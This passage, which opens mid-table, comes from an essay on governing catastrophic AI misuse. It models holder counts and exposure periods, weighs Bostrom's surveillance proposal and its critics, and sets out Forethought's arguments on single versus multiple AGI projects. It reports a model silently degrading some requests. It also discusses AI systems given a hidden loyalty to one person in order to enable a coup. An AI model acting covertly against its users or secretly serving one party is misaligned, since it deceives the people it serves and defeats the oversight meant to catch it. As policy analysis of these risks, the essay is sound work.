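| Remedy | The damage that follows | Spare capacity, plans for rapid repair, compensation |

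The effects of the three types multiply. If each type halved its part of the problem, expected damage would fall to an eighth, provided the number of holders stayed the same. If the number of holders then rose tenfold, expected damage would be 25 per cent higher than at the start.

In biology, checks on synthetic DNA, special equipment and controlled materials are probably the best place to start. These checks help whether the attacker's model is open or closed, as the EA Forum post *Thoughts on Governing Catastrophic AI Misuse Risk* argues.

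### An example with dates

How much the buffer helps depends on how long the defence takes. Suppose that:

1. A closed model first gains some dangerous capability in month 0, and its developer announces this.
2. An open-weight model matches it in month 6, which is in line with recent lags.
3. Defenders start work in month 0 and need 18 months. Their defence gives no protection until it is complete.
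4. As soon as the weights are public, 20,000 organisations become holders.
5. Each holder's yearly chance of causing a catastrophe, p, is one in a million until the defence is ready.

Only the lag comes from measurements. The exposed period runs from month 6 to month 18, so the holders accumulate 20,000 holder-years without a defence in place, and the chance of a catastrophe in that time is about 2 per cent. (The few companies that hold the capability before month 6 add almost nothing.)

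| Change to the example | Exposed period | Holder-years | Chance of a catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12 months | 20,000 | 2% |
| Developers keep the weights private for 3 more months | 9 months | 15,000 | 1.5% |
| A forecast lets defenders start 6 months sooner | 6 months | 10,000 | 1% |
| Both | 3 months | 5,000 | 0.5% |
| Defenders don't start until the weights are public | 18 months | 30,000 | 3% |

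A month of delay is worth as much as a month of earlier preparation, but it keeps the model from everyone who would have used it for something good. Starting early costs defenders money, which is wasted if the forecast was wrong. Delay also works only if every developer able to publish such a model holds back, while defenders can start early without anyone's permission.

Real defences arrive gradually. If protection spread evenly over the 18 months, a third of targets would be protected when the weights came out, and an average of two-thirds would be protected over the following year. That would cut the risk to about 0.7 per cent if attackers chose their targets at random. Because they don't, the risk would be between 0.7 and 2 per cent, depending on how easily they could find unprotected targets.

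The risk also continues after the exposed period ends. If the finished defence cuts p to one in ten million, 20,000 holders together still have a 0.2 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe each year. Over ten years, that adds up to as much risk as the whole exposed period, even if no new holders appear.

Toner also warns that the buffer could disappear if someone discovers a technique that suddenly makes models already publicly available much better at hacking. The lag would then be zero, and the exposed period would last the full 18 months.

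### Watching everyone

Bostrom concludes that if no defence worked, only far more effective preventive policing, together with stronger global governance, could protect a civilisation against most of the dangerous technologies it might invent.

He describes a "High-tech Panopticon" to show what intensive preventive policing might look like. Everyone wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, whose cameras and microphones send encrypted recordings to a computer. If software detects suspicious activity, a "freedom officer" watches the recording and can question the wearer or send the police. The names suggest that he meant the picture to be disturbing.

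He calculates that if the price fell to about $140 per person a year, monitoring the entire world would cost less than 1 per cent of world output. The total would be over $1 trillion a year, less than half of what the world spends on its armed forces. He thinks the system might even save money by nearly eliminating many crimes. The $140 is a hypothetical price, and he doesn't estimate what the system would have cost when he was writing.

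False alarms might be manageable. If the software wrongly flagged one person in 10,000 each day, it would raise about 800,000 false alarms a day. About 17,000 officers working eight-hour days could check them all if each check took ten minutes. Missed attackers are a bigger problem, because a scientist preparing an attack can look much like one doing ordinary research.

The number of attackers the system could miss without a catastrophe depends on how many people each could kill. Suppose 8,000 people want to cause mass destruction. If each could kill 150,000 people, stopping 99 per cent of them would leave 80 attacks and 12 million deaths, a hundredth of Bostrom's threshold. If any one of them could kill a billion, stopping 99.99 per cent would still leave a 55 per cent chance that at least one succeeded.

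Bostrom also wants stronger global governance, partly because a single state that refused to monitor its people could be a haven for attackers. In theory, he writes, one superpower could provide it without a world government, if it was dominant enough to impose a solution on everyone else in an emergency.

If Bostrom is right about the danger, governments would have to build the monitoring system before they need it and keep it mostly switched off. Someone could publish a dangerous discovery and leave them only hours or days to respond, while the system would take many years to build. Bostrom admits that this would be "turnkey totalitarianism", which is risky even if nobody intends to use it. He suggests requiring several independent parties to agree before the system operates and letting officials see only what they need.

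Bostrom also concedes that monitoring could protect dictators from rebellion and let an intolerant majority impose its views. People who thought everything they did was on record might become timid and conventional. If a harmful ideology captured a world government, no other country would be left to show that there was a better way. He says that the vulnerable world hypothesis is a reason to adopt these measures, but leaves open whether the world should adopt them, all things considered.

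For the near future he suggests much milder steps, such as background checks for staff in some laboratories. Customers could also order DNA from a small number of closely monitored companies instead of buying their own synthesis machines. These steps would protect only against particular dangers, but they are reversible.

### Whether the protector is safer than the threat

The critic who proposed vaccines and protective equipment as an answer to engineered pandemics also argues that a global surveillance state would probably increase the risk of catastrophe. Governments caused many of the deadliest events in history by killing or starving their own people. None of those events killed 15 per cent of humanity, but the governments responsible each ruled only part of the world.

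On the same argument, a state that exists to prevent every disaster must first stay in power, so it would have a reason to crush opponents and suppress innovation that might create rivals. It would also want nuclear weapons and powerful AI for itself. A government with the power to solve a problem may still not solve it. Many governments could stop subsidising fossil fuels, for example, but continue because the people who benefit are well organised.

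Others have replied that the critic treats Bostrom's analysis as a recommendation, and that the world might need unusually strict monitoring only for a few dangerous decades. The critic answers that nobody has designed a government that would reliably give up such powers. This answer is strong because a system that stops small groups from plotting in secret would also stop them from plotting against a tyrant.

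The critic's own proposal, to speed up technology generally, is less convincing. The critic assumes that every dangerous invention has an antidote and that faster progress brings the antidote sooner. But even if scientists discovered a deadly virus and its vaccine on the same day, defenders would need billions of doses to protect people from a single release.

### Fewer holders, or less power for each

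The same trade-off applies to AI companies and the governments that oversee them. With fewer holders, fewer people can misuse a capability, but each holder has more power over everyone else. *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023), an essay from the research group fast.ai, objected that early proposals for regulating frontier AI would concentrate power in this way. It argued that anyone with the full version of a very powerful model would have far more power than people who could use it only through a restricted service, and that this gap would be unsustainable.

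An example with invented numbers shows how adding holders can raise the risk of catastrophe while lowering the risk that one holder seizes power. Suppose each holder has a one in 10,000 chance of causing a catastrophe each year. Suppose also that a lone holder would have a 2 per cent chance each year of using its position to seize power, and that this risk falls in inverse proportion to the number of holders because they can expose and resist one another.

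| Holders | Catastrophe from misuse or accident | Seizure of power | Either |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01% | 2% | 2% |
| 5 | 0.05% | 0.4% | 0.45% |
| 14 | 0.14% | 0.14% | 0.28% |
| 100 | 1% | 0.02% | 1% |
| 1,000 | 9.5% | 0.002% | 9.5% |

If the yearly risk of misuse with N holders is aN and the yearly risk of a seizure of power is b/N, the total risk is lowest when N is √(b/a), or about 14 in this example. If each holder were a hundred times less likely to misuse the AI, the best number would be about 140. A monopoly and unlimited spread both do badly in this example, but the actual optimum could be almost anywhere, since nobody has measured a or b.

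Adding the two risks together also treats them as equally bad. Bostrom's threshold counts deaths and lost output, so a dictatorship that lasted for centuries might never reach it. Having more holders reduces the danger of a seizure of power only if they are independent of one another. Five companies that answer to the same president may do little to restrain that president. A billion customers of one company do even less, because the company can cut off their access.

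Restrictions have already given companies and officials this kind of discretion. The Stimson Center reports that when Anthropic released Fable 5, the model silently downgraded requests that looked like attempts at distillation. After researchers objected, Anthropic apologised and made the downgrades visible. The export controls on the same models followed a public clash between the government and the company over military use of AI, so people suspected that the government had motives besides safety. Even so, the Stimson Center accepts that a temporary restriction may have been right for Mythos.

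Open Forum's *Balance of terror* responds to such worries by arguing that the alternative to open distribution is regulation by accountable, elected governments, and that some people wrongly treat any safeguard as authoritarian. This is a fair reply to people who reject all regulation, but it is less reassuring about AI powerful enough to help an elected government stop being accountable.

### One project or several

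*Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024, updated March 2025), by the research organisation Forethought, examines whether Western governments should merge their efforts to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do nearly all intellectual work as well as people. A merger would be the most extreme way to limit the number of holders short of a ban.

Merging Western companies' AI projects into one could help reduce the risk of having many holders of powerful AI. The companies would no longer race each other, and thieves would have fewer security systems to attack. The single project would also have more money for security and closer help from the government. If it kept its model weights safe, fewer terrorists and hostile groups would get them.

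But a single project would be a more tempting target, and foreign governments might attack it harder and sooner. In the example of five developers that each have a 2 per cent yearly chance of losing their weights, one project would be safer unless its own yearly chance was nearly 10 per cent. China might also respond by speeding up, so a race between countries could replace the one between companies. Competition also sometimes makes developers safer, because they examine each other's models and want to look more responsible than their rivals.

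Forethought's main worry is a coup. Coups have so far needed the cooperation of soldiers and officials, some of whom refused. AI systems could do more of these people's work. A developer might also give its systems a secret loyalty, so that they served one person while appearing to serve everyone. If there were several AI projects, experts at rival projects would have the skill to discover this and a reason to reveal it. Competition also pushes companies to sell their best models, whereas a monopolist could keep them for itself.

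Forethought concludes that a single project is "probably net bad" because it concentrates power, but stresses that it is very unsure. It says it might be wrong if, for example, governments can't secure several projects at once, or if the spread of world-ending technologies is more dangerous than concentrated power. The second possibility is the many-holders argument, which Forethought says it doubts but hasn't modelled.

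It also argues that having a good version of either arrangement matters more than which one is chosen. A single project could do only the initial training and safety testing, then share models almost as good as its best with private companies, which would adapt and sell them. Or several projects could continue, but each would need a central body's approval before training a much more capable model.

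*AGI and World Government*, another Forethought paper, considers what would follow if the first AGI project became so powerful that it was in effect a world government. It argues that this possibility makes it more desirable for a coalition of democratic countries to run the project, under an arrangement that expires on a fixed date. Countries outside the coalition would share the benefits and get credible assurances about their sovereignty.

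An expiry date would answer part of the objection to Bostrom's monitoring system, but only if the project obeyed it. Forethought sees the same weakness in any rule a single project adopts to restrain itself, since the project could drop the rule once it was powerful enough. A company with rivals is less free to drop its rules because its customers can leave.
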